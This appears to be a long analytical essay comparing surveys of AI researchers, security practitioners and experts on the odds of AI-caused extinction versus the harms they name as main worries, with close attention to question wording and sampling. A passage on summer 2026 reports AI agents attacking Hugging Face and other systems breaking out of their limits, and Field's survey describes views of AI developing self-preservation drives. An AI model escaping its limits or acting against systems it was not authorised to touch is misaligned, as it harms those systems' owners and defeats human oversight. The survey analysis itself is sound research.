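Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess at probabilities even though the guesses are unreliable. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. People have often claimed that none are, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, she argues that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that decides to hurry a technology along, or to regulate it strictly, is already betting on the size of its benefits and harms, and it may do better with the rough guesses of many informed people than with the unstated guesses of a few officials.

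The UCL survey gives some support to her first reason, since about one in ten respondents named a worry about advanced AI unprompted. Her second reason is harder to reconcile with the UCL team's view that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But deciding to leave future risks for later also requires a judgment about how likely they are.

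### AI Impacts' criticisms of the UCL survey

The UCL team and AI Impacts have criticized each other's work. The UCL team first published its results in March 2025, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*. In October 2025, AI Impacts argued in its FAQ that the UCL survey was weaker than its own in most relevant ways, despite having a sample 53 percent larger. The later March 2026 paper answers some of the objections.

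The first objection to the UCL survey is its low response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4 percent and the UCL paper at 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, but they are based on different counts. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6 percent), 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3 percent). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15 percent answered at least one question and 14 percent reached the end. Completion rates are the fairest comparison, and AI Impacts' 14 percent is more than twice the UCL survey's 5.3 percent. The gap probably narrowed in 2024, when a smaller share of researchers replied to AI Impacts.

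Payment may explain much of the difference, since only AI Impacts offered any. People who complete a survey for free are presumably more interested in its subject. AI Impacts adds that the UCL team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The 2026 paper mentions the two reminders and accepts some self-selection but, unlike AI Impacts in 2023, doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents. This is the UCL survey's most serious weakness, because more than 95 percent of the researchers it invited are missing from the results.

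It is hard to say how the missing answers would change the figures. The invitation might have attracted people interested in AI's effects on society, who would tend to name misinformation or inequality, or it might equally have attracted people alarmed about AI in general. For existential risk to reach 10 percent among everyone invited, non-respondents would have to name it about three times as often as respondents did. The data don't rule that out, but respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, a separate sample, also rated misinformation as a much greater concern than the scenarios closest to extinction.

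AI Impacts also objects that the UCL authors chose the survey population themselves and that the selection was not transparent. The 2026 paper largely answers this by listing the arXiv headings, the dates and the number of authors at each step. Choosing arXiv headings is no more arbitrary than choosing six conferences and journals, though it produces a broader group. The AI Impacts sample is better for learning what leading machine-learning researchers think, while the UCL sample comes closer to representing everyone who does research with or about AI.

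The last complaint is that the UCL team appears to have excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys. The paper's analysis does leave out 1,058 of the 5,318. According to the paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, so missing consent is the likely explanation, though it seems odd that one in five people would finish a survey without agreeing to take part. AI Impacts itself removed an even larger share of replies in 2024. Such exclusions are harmless if the people left out hold much the same views as the rest, and neither team has shown that its exclusions changed the results.

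### Why privacy came first in an older survey

Only 4.0 percent of UCL's respondents mentioned privacy, barely more than mentioned existential risk. Privacy is often listed among experts' main worries about AI partly because it came first in an earlier survey. In October and November 2023, Elon University asked technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and analysts about AI's effects by 2040. The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) found that 79 percent expected the effect on privacy to be more negative than positive. Wealth inequality came next at 70 percent, then politics and elections at 67 percent and warfare at 61 percent. Employment was eighth at 43 percent.

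About 250 experts answered these questions, in what the centre calls a non-scientific canvassing. In a poll of 1,021 American adults the same autumn, privacy also ranked first, at 66 percent, but employment ranked second, at 55 percent. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about privacy and less pessimistic about jobs.

The Elon experts judged 25 aspects of life separately, so all of them could call the effect on privacy negative without any of them considering it the biggest problem. *Technology experts, general public forecast impact of artificial intelligence by 2040*, Elon University's announcement of the results, presents the 79 percent as the "biggest concern", but the question can't show that. The list also had no entry for human extinction or misuse, so neither could have come first.

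The centre asked about existential risk separately. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it likely that AGI could pose such a risk at some point, probably after 2040, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. Many in the same group wrote that their first concern was what people would do with AI, rather than AI "going rogue".

Besides the open question, the UCL survey included a list of possible negative effects, from which the same respondents could choose as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew, 77 percent selected misinformation and 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent. In the open answers, the figures were 8.8 percent for misinformation and 4.0 percent for privacy. A list reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought to write down, and this one let them choose more than one.

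Experts choosing from a list don't always rank privacy highly, though. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which is more recent than the Elon canvassing, asked experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Privacy was not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. The loss of a shared sense of reality and AI systems with dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6 percent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so even the leading one got only about twice that. Dangerous capabilities finished almost level with disinformation, much as worries about advanced AI do in the UCL answers after merging.

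## Do the same people give high odds and name near-term harms?

The high odds of extinction come from the AI Impacts surveys, and the finding that few researchers name existential risk comes from the UCL survey, which used a separate sample. Percentages from separate samples can't show that any one person both gives high odds of extinction and names other risks instead. Suppose one survey finds that 40 percent of households in a town own a dog, and another finds that 40 percent own a cat. The results would be the same whether those households all owned both animals or none of them did.

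AI researchers might fall into two camps, one that gives extinction high odds and worries about it most, and another that gives it almost no chance and worries about misinformation. The field would then produce both headline results even if no individual researcher held both views. There would be no need to explain how someone can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud.

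### The smallest possible overlap

Arithmetic rules out the extreme version of this picture, in which the two groups don't overlap at all. Two groups must overlap by at least the sum of their shares minus 100 percent. If 70 percent of households owned a dog and 60 percent owned a cat, at least 30 percent would have to own both, because at most 30 percent could own a cat without a dog.

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and 83 percent rated false information a substantial or extreme concern. So at least 34 percent (51 + 83 − 100) gave both answers. The table shows how 100 researchers would have to answer for the overlap to be that small.

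| | Substantial or extreme concern about false information | Less concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction odds of 10% or more | 34 | 17 | 51 |
| Lower odds | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The overlap is unlikely to be this small, because that would require every researcher who gives low odds to be seriously concerned about false information. If the two answers were unrelated, about 42 percent of researchers would give both, and the overlap can't exceed 51 percent. Even at the minimum, two-thirds of those who gave at least a 10 percent chance would also be seriously concerned about false information, as would about a third of those who gave 25 percent or more.

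The calculation assumes that the people who rated the scenarios were typical of the whole sample. AI Impacts chose them at random, so the error should be only a few percentage points.

However, the 34 percent shows only that many researchers take both dangers seriously, not that they put misinformation first. The UCL survey is more useful here because it asked for a single worry. At most 12 percent of those who answered named one about advanced AI. If they would have answered the extinction question as the AI Impacts respondents did, at least 39 percent of researchers (51 − 12) would give extinction a 10 percent chance or more without naming an advanced-AI worry. At least 14 percent would give it a 25 percent chance or more without naming one, which is over half of everyone who gives such high odds.

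These figures depend on the two samples representing the same population, which they don't quite do. The UCL sample includes scientists from other fields who apply AI, and the great majority of researchers invited to either survey didn't respond. But the conclusion would hold even if the figures were fairly far off. If non-response inflated the AI Impacts figure, and only 32 percent of all researchers would give extinction a 10 percent chance or more, at least 20 percent would still do so without naming advanced AI as a worry. The overlap could disappear only if the share giving those odds fell to 12 percent, or if many more researchers named advanced AI than the UCL team found.

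However, we can't tell from the 2024 AI Impacts survey's percentages whether many researchers, or any, fit the clearest example of the puzzle: someone who gives extinction at least a 10 percent chance and is seriously concerned about false information but not about AI causing a disaster. In the survey, 49 percent gave extinction lower odds, 17 percent were less concerned about false information, and 43 percent were seriously concerned about a disaster. Those three groups add up to 109 percent, so together they could include every researcher in the survey. They could also overlap enough to leave many researchers who fit the description.

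AI Impacts has made its survey data public, but nobody appears to have published a table matching each person's probability of extinction with the same person's ratings of the scenarios. Such a table would show how many people give extinction high odds and also name near-term harms. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 2,637 answered a version of the extinction question and 1,345 rated the scenarios, so at least 1,204 did both and could be included.

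### What national security practitioners answered

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked the same people both kinds of question in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents were mostly policy practitioners rather than AI researchers, though 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

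Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Of these respondents, 72 percent put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each in the top three for 39 percent.

The same people estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them gave at least 10 percent. Since 72 percent put misuse among their top three threats, at least 59 percent (72 + 87 − 100) did that and also gave loss of control at least a 10 percent chance. Both answers come from the same respondents, so this calculation doesn't assume that two samples match.

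At least 48 percent gave loss of control a 10 percent chance or more but did not include the ceding of agency in their top three threats. Some of them may have seen loss of control as part of another threat on the list. One respondent, for example, wrote that "poor cybersecurity will enable many of these other risks".

The 33 percent is the median probability that respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, gave to AI escaping human control. Most thought it less likely than not, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 percent. The survey's web page wrongly gives 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili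 said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which the survey doesn't support either.

Most of these practitioners put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, so they also don't hold quite the pair of views that makes the AI researchers' answers puzzling. They gave higher odds to a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, but only 26 percent put that chance at 10 percent or more. Many evidently think that people could lose control of AI without mass deaths. Several described loss of control as a slow erosion of human oversight rather than a sudden failure, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied" along the way.

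The AI Impacts question about extinction also covers permanent disempowerment. If AI researchers separate the two as sharply as these practitioners do, most of the probability they report may be for a future in which people survive but lose control. That would make their answers less puzzling, since such a future may frighten people less than extinction does. But nobody has shown that AI researchers think this way, and the practitioners' question about control could include losses that weren't severe for humanity as a whole.

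The practitioners did care about catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both this question and the one about how likely the catastrophe was, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. The team compared each person's answers to these two questions, but it doesn't report doing the same for threats and the odds of losing control.

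Respondents' top worry also depended on the subject they were asked about. For military uses of AI, the most common choice was AI speeding up decisions beyond human command, which 62 percent placed in their top three. This is a worry about control, yet the same people put misuse first when asked about national security as a whole. People who have spent their careers thinking about hostile states will naturally think of them when asked about threats to national security.

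The survey has clear weaknesses. The institute recruited through its contacts and their contacts, and 111 of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. The team acknowledges that people who see AI as an important policy issue are probably over-represented. It ran the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the threats near the top of the list. These problems make the percentages a less reliable guide to national security staff in general, but they don't remove the overlap among the 111 people who answered.

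### Severity and concern in the Delphi study

In the Delphi study of 272 experts, the risks people chose as their top concerns were not always the ones the panel rated most severe. Experts rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

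*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments take no new steps to reduce them. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. These probabilities shouldn't be combined into one overall figure because the categories overlap, according to MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

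A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than human extinction, so a 10 percent answer here isn't comparable to one in the AI Impacts survey. The study can't show how experts who give extinction high odds choose their worries, but it shows whether experts worry most about what they consider most dangerous.

The same people often do both. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power ranked in the top five for both severity and concern. Competition between AI developers shared the highest severity score but wasn't among the top five concerns. Those did include disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which weren't in the top five for severity.

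The study highlights overreliance, which means depending too heavily on AI or using it unsafely. It ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Most of the panel had presumably seen colleagues or students trust a chatbot too much, even if they didn't expect overreliance to cause a million deaths.

AI misalignment is more closely related to extinction. The experts who rated it gave it about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without new safeguards. That is higher than the 12.8 percent for false or misleading information, which ranked among the five most severe risks by average score. Yet misalignment wasn't among the panel's top five concerns.

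The study's design doesn't let us conclude that individual experts worry about risks they consider less dangerous. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own areas of expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, but everyone could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern. Specialists in misalignment may have both rated it severe and chosen it as a concern, while the rest of the panel chose other risks.

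The study offers two possible explanations. Risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind for reasons that have little to do with their severity, or experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The data are public, so someone could compare each specialist group's severity ratings with that group's top concerns. Both questions covered the same five years, so it's unlikely that the differences arose because experts were thinking about the near future in one answer and the distant future in the other.

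The panel is also not a random sample of people who work on AI. The team recruited experts through its own database, personal referrals and a public form where experts could nominate themselves. It warns that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

### A small poll in October 2026

Cybernews polled 103 researchers about both the greatest risk from AI and danger to humanity. According to Playtech, 37.9 percent chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, as the greatest risk over the next ten years. Another 28.2 percent chose effects on society, such as concentration of power or economic disruption, and 20.4 percent chose misalignment.

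Respondents also rated how plausible it is that an AI system able to improve itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Based on the percentages, 31 people found this very plausible and 34 found it somewhat plausible. Only 21 named misalignment as the greatest risk. So at least 44 of the 103 researchers found a major risk from self-improving AI plausible but named something else as the greatest risk, including at least 10 who found it very plausible.

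The time limits can't explain this, because anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. But a researcher could call a danger somewhat plausible and still put its probability at 2 percent. Someone could also believe that a self-improving system will be dangerous mainly because of the people who control it, and naming misuse would be consistent with that belief.

A much larger share of respondents chose misalignment in the Cybernews survey than in the UCL survey, where 4 percent named alignment and control. Cybernews respondents chose from a few broad categories, while UCL respondents wrote their own answers, so we can learn little from the difference about whether opinion has changed.

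The poll's main weakness is its sampling. Participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that weren't peer-reviewed. Playtech doesn't give a response rate or explain how Cybernews found the participants. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the larger percentages by about nine points in either direction. Playtech cautions that the poll doesn't represent a consensus among scientists. Even a small, unrepresentative sample can still show that some people hold both views.

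### What people with the highest odds prioritise

If high odds normally lead to worry, people who give the highest odds of extinction should also name extinction as their main worry. One such group met at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. None of them gave less than 5 percent. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so the figures aren't purely about AI.

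Many of these people work on existential risk for a living, which fits their odds, but their priorities within the field are more surprising. The organisers asked whether people who work on existential risks should put more or less effort into various dangers. Respondents most strongly supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort there. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer leaned slightly towards less effort.

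Attendees could also pick up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of the fourteen options. Advocacy, policy and governance were among the leading choices.

The question was about where additional effort should go, so the answers are not a ranking of worries. A person can consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets more attention than the alternatives. One attendee said that all the issues were extremely important and that the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Opinions also depended on when people expected AGI. Those who thought there was an even chance of it by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and the others leaned towards less.

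The results show that people can give catastrophe a one-in-four chance and still rank the misuse of AI by humans as the top priority for extra work. But they can't show how high odds affect a typical researcher's priorities, because the organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, and some attendees had read essays arguing for more attention to human takeover before they answered.

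### Are there two camps after all?

The best evidence for two camps comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field asked another group of 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers tended to follow two patterns.

Field calls one pattern the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own were more likely to agree that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view believe that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

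The professional groups differed considerably on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If the AI Impacts sample contained two groups this far apart, its averages would describe neither group well.

But many of Field's respondents hold views from both camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Similarly, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both that and the first statement.

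These answers can be consistent. A researcher may believe that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that specialists should still work on it, just as an engineer may think flying is safe because other engineers worry about crashes. Such a researcher could give extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance and name misinformation as the main worry.

The links between the beliefs are also fairly weak. Field connected two answers when their correlation was 0.25 or higher, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the links were stronger, but Field's clusters are best understood as tendencies rather than separate groups of people.

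Field's other main finding is that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Respondents rated their own familiarity with concepts including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about advanced AI have more reason to read about it.

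Low familiarity with the idea that AI could cause extinction might help explain why the same researcher gives different answers to different questions. Someone who knows little about the idea may enter 5 or 10 percent when AI Impacts asks for a number, but is less likely to think of extinction when answering an open-ended question.

Field's survey had a response rate of 10 percent. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of respondents, or about ten people at most, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The averages for that group could be quite different in a larger sample.

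### Before and after the summer of 2026

Nearly all of these answers predate the AI incidents of July and August 2026. The UCL and AI Impacts surveys date from 2024, the Delphi study ran from September to November 2025, and the summit's organisers collected answers in February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey on 15 July 2026, just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that companies and a government institute then disclosed several other cases that summer in which advanced AI systems broke out of their limits and acted against real computer systems.

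Loss of control had been a largely theoretical danger for many respondents to the earlier surveys. By August, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories aren't a representative sample of the field, but given how many there were, many researchers were probably thinking about the subject.

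The Cybernews poll came after these events, and misuse was still the most common answer. Only about one in five researchers put misalignment first, which suggests that they need more than vivid examples of AI systems escaping control to do so. Even fewer might have chosen it in June, but Cybernews has no earlier round to compare with. The categories also don't separate the incidents cleanly, because a researcher might see an AI system that hacks a company as misaligned, misused or badly tested.

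In the Cybernews poll, 55 percent of respondents wanted companies to slow down (39.2 percent) or pause (15.7 percent) work on the most advanced systems, compared with 34 percent who preferred slower progress in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. The questions and samples differ too much to attribute the increase to the incidents. Sixty-six percent of Cybernews respondents named misuse or effects on society, rather than misalignment, as the greatest risk, so at least a fifth of all respondents must have named one of these and also wanted a slowdown or pause.

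## How much of the gap comes from the way the questions are asked?

The UCL team asked researchers to describe one worry in their own words, while AI Impacts asked for the percentage chance of a catastrophe it named. The questions therefore differ in whether respondents see the danger mentioned, how many dangers they can give, whether they answer with a number, and what counts as a catastrophe. Most of these differences widen the gap between the two headline figures, some far more than others.

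### Naming a danger without a reminder

Open questions produce low figures for anything that people take seriously but don't think of first. For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one random group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Another group heard a list of four problems that people rarely mentioned unprompted (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and could choose one or name something else. Only 2.4 percent of the first group named any of the four, while 60 percent of the second group chose one of them.

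The list reminded people of these problems but also steered them away from what they would otherwise have said. Something similar may have happened in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents could add a danger of their own to the eleven they rated. Grace and colleagues report that only 115 of 1,345 did so. Neither kind of question gives a pure measure of concern, because an open answer shows what comes to mind and a choice from a list shows what people take seriously once someone else has mentioned it.

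The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised a separate objection in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). He argued that asking for the "most important problem" mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Voters care about the economy in good years too, but they mainly name it as a problem in bad ones. UCL asked about worry rather than importance, but answers to its question could mix the two in the same way. A researcher may consider human survival more important than anything else and still not see extinction as a current problem, because no system in use today seems capable of causing it. Deepfakes are already a problem, so the open answers would lean towards near-term harms like these, even among people who think extinction matters more.

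In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving examples. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked people in Britain to choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Written down unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
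|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who chose AI from a list of causes was almost twice the share who wrote it down unprompted. The real difference is probably larger, because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each from the list, while nearly everyone in the later poll wrote down three. AI made up perhaps 8 percent of all the causes chosen from the list and about 3 percent of those written down.

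Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The second explanation could also apply to researchers. A computer scientist who writes "human extinction" on a colleague's survey form may worry about sounding like a science-fiction fan, even if the form is anonymous, but entering 5 percent in a box that someone else has provided doesn't carry that risk.

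The same organisation had earlier surveyed Americans on the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15 percent, although the most common was about 1 percent. So the public also gives high odds when asked for a number and seldom mentions AI when asked an open question. This is only a loose parallel, because the surveys took place in different countries. AI researchers should also need less reminding than the public that some people fear extinction from AI, especially after the open letters of 2023.

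### One worry or several

Asking for a single worry forces people to rank their concerns. When asked for probabilities and ratings instead, a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and also rate misinformation as an extreme concern. The shares that Grace and colleagues published imply that respondents in 2023 had substantial or extreme concern about more than five of the eleven scenarios on average. If each respondent had been asked for only one worry, an average of more than four of those concerns would have gone unrecorded.

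The researchers in the UCL survey also selected harms from a list, which gives an idea of how much their written answers left out. About nine times as many selected misinformation as wrote it down, and about sixteen times as many selected the misuse of personal data as wrote about privacy. If the ratio for existential risk were similar, the 3.4 percent who wrote it down would imply that between 30 and 55 percent would select it from a list.

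This is a rough guess, because the percentages for rare worries may shrink more or less than those for common ones, and the list and the coded categories don't match exactly. But the share of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey who rated an AI-caused disaster a substantial or extreme concern was 43 percent, in the middle of that range. The two surveys' figures of 3 and 43 percent could therefore reflect much the same level of concern.

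*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey that included both kinds of question, with answers from 273 Harvard undergraduates. About 40 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Students could also write down their biggest concerns about generative AI. The researchers sorted 134 of these answers by hand and put 44 under job loss, 17 under overreliance, 16 under misinformation and 9 under extinction.

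If the students who answered the open question were as likely as the others to agree with the statement about extinction, about 54 of them would have agreed, six times as many as named extinction. The gap is similar for economic inequality. Half of all the students agreed that they were worried about AI increasing it, but only 11 named it in the open question, again about one in six of those expected to agree. Few people would conclude from this that students don't really care about inequality, so the similar gap for extinction is not a good reason to doubt that most of the students who agreed with that statement meant it.

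Concern about job loss fell much less when the question was open. Around 45 percent of students were worried that AI would harm their career plans, and a third of the open answers were about jobs. Students who would soon be looking for work may already have had jobs in mind.

The Harvard survey can't show how AI researchers would answer. Only about half of the students wrote down a concern, and Hirabayashi and colleagues note that computer science students were over-represented. A student who fears future systems that act on their own might also not think of them as "generative AI", and the open question would then have missed that fear. A student could also agree that extinction risk should be a priority because extinction would be so terrible, even while thinking it has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

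### Percentages and "1 in X"

The open-ended question affects the low figure in the puzzle, while the way people enter probabilities affects the high one and could in principle remove the puzzle entirely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which some participants first saw examples of unlikely events and then gave the odds of an AI catastrophe in the form "1 in X". One example, according to AI Impacts, was the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These participants gave odds almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

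Dividing 5 percent by a million gives 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers really thought extinction was that unlikely, it would not be odd for them to worry more about fraud. But the participants were college graduates rather than AI researchers, as Grace and colleagues point out, and training in statistics may make researchers less sensitive to such examples.

AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more. If answers of 5 percent stood for tiny numbers, answers of 10 and 50 percent presumably would too. Otherwise, plenty of the true answers would be above 10 percent and hardly any would be around 5, which would be strange. AI Impacts accepts that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for tiny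 fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely move the mean.

These replies are strong against the idea that researchers meant to enter a tiny number and failed, but weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind and took their sense of scale from the question. A percentage box suggests an answer between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests odds like one in 100,000 or one in a million. If such hints guided respondents, a researcher who entered 25 percent might have given a far lower figure after reading the lightning example, and the many high answers would not be evidence against an effect of question format.

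However, the low figures could be skewed too. Examples of very rare events may push people towards very small numbers, just as a percentage box may push them towards large ones. AI Impacts similarly says that, even if the effect is real, someone would still have to show that the low answers are more reliable. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered.

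When AI Impacts replied in October 2025, it knew of only one time anyone had observed this effect. It also doubts that people would stick to the lower numbers. If they did, estimates would probably fall as people thought more about the subject and came across other unlikely events to compare it with. But respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities that were similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. This is only weak evidence for AI Impacts' view, because people who find a danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

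People who regularly work with small probabilities provide better evidence. Karger and colleagues also asked superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and specialists about the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38 percent for the superforecasters and 3 percent for the AI experts. The superforecasters' median is about a thirteenth of the 5 percent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but about 76,000 times as high as 1 in 20 million. Practice with small probabilities may lower people's estimates, but it doesn't seem to reduce them to almost nothing.

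The format of a question can change AI researchers' answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50 percent chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probability at each. The first group's answers put the 50 percent date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Doubling the estimate is a large effect for a change that ought not to matter. But a shift of the same size would only reduce a 10 percent chance of extinction to 5 percent, which would still not explain why these experts name other risks as their main worries. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a 1 percent chance, far more than most people would accept from any technology.

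### What counts as a catastrophe

The extinction question in the AI Impacts survey also covers permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, treats extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Humanity isn't extinct if a small population survives. Disempowerment doesn't have to begin with a disaster, since people could gradually lose their influence and the means of getting it back. A researcher who expects no deaths could therefore still give a high probability in the survey.

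AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability that researchers give to extinction or disempowerment. A researcher who enters 10 percent could mean 2 percent for extinction and 8 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts adds that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if "extinction" brings to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does. Its team tested new questions by asking trial respondents to think aloud as they answered, which should catch wording that people misunderstand. But these tests don't show how thousands of later respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes.

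The evidence is mixed on whether experts separate extinction from loss of control. The national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology gave high odds of losing control of AI and very low odds of extinction. But when Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone, the AI experts' median was 3 percent by 2100, while AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5 percent to extinction and disempowerment together within 100 years. If the two groups thought alike, extinction would make up more than half of the total. That comparison is weak, because Karger and colleagues had only 59 specialists across AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and the uncertainty range for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

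The broad wording raises the probabilities but may do little to increase the number of people who name existential risk as their main worry. Someone who fears a slow loss of human influence wouldn't necessarily write "extinction" when UCL asks what worries them. One respondent wrote about "Widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement." O'Donovan and colleagues put this answer in a category about human oversight, which is reasonable because the respondent may have been thinking only of courts or hospitals. But someone who gives permanent disempowerment an 8 percent chance might describe that worry in the same words.

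It is also unclear how much researchers would mind a gradual loss of influence. One of the eleven scenarios that AI Impacts' respondents rated in 2023 was about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals that "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". Grace and colleagues ranked it tenth by the share of respondents who felt extreme concern. A reduced role is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, so the low rank doesn't show that researchers would be unconcerned about the latter. Still, if much of the 10 percent reflects a gradual loss of influence, it is easier to understand why it isn't at the top of their worries.

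### The effect of a few words

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of its questions, which isolates the effect of wording. In 2023, adding a hundred-year limit to the extinction question lowered the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance from 47 to 41 percent, while naming the inability to control AI as the cause raised it to 51 percent. These effects are modest, and no version brought the share close to the few percent who name existential risk in the UCL survey.

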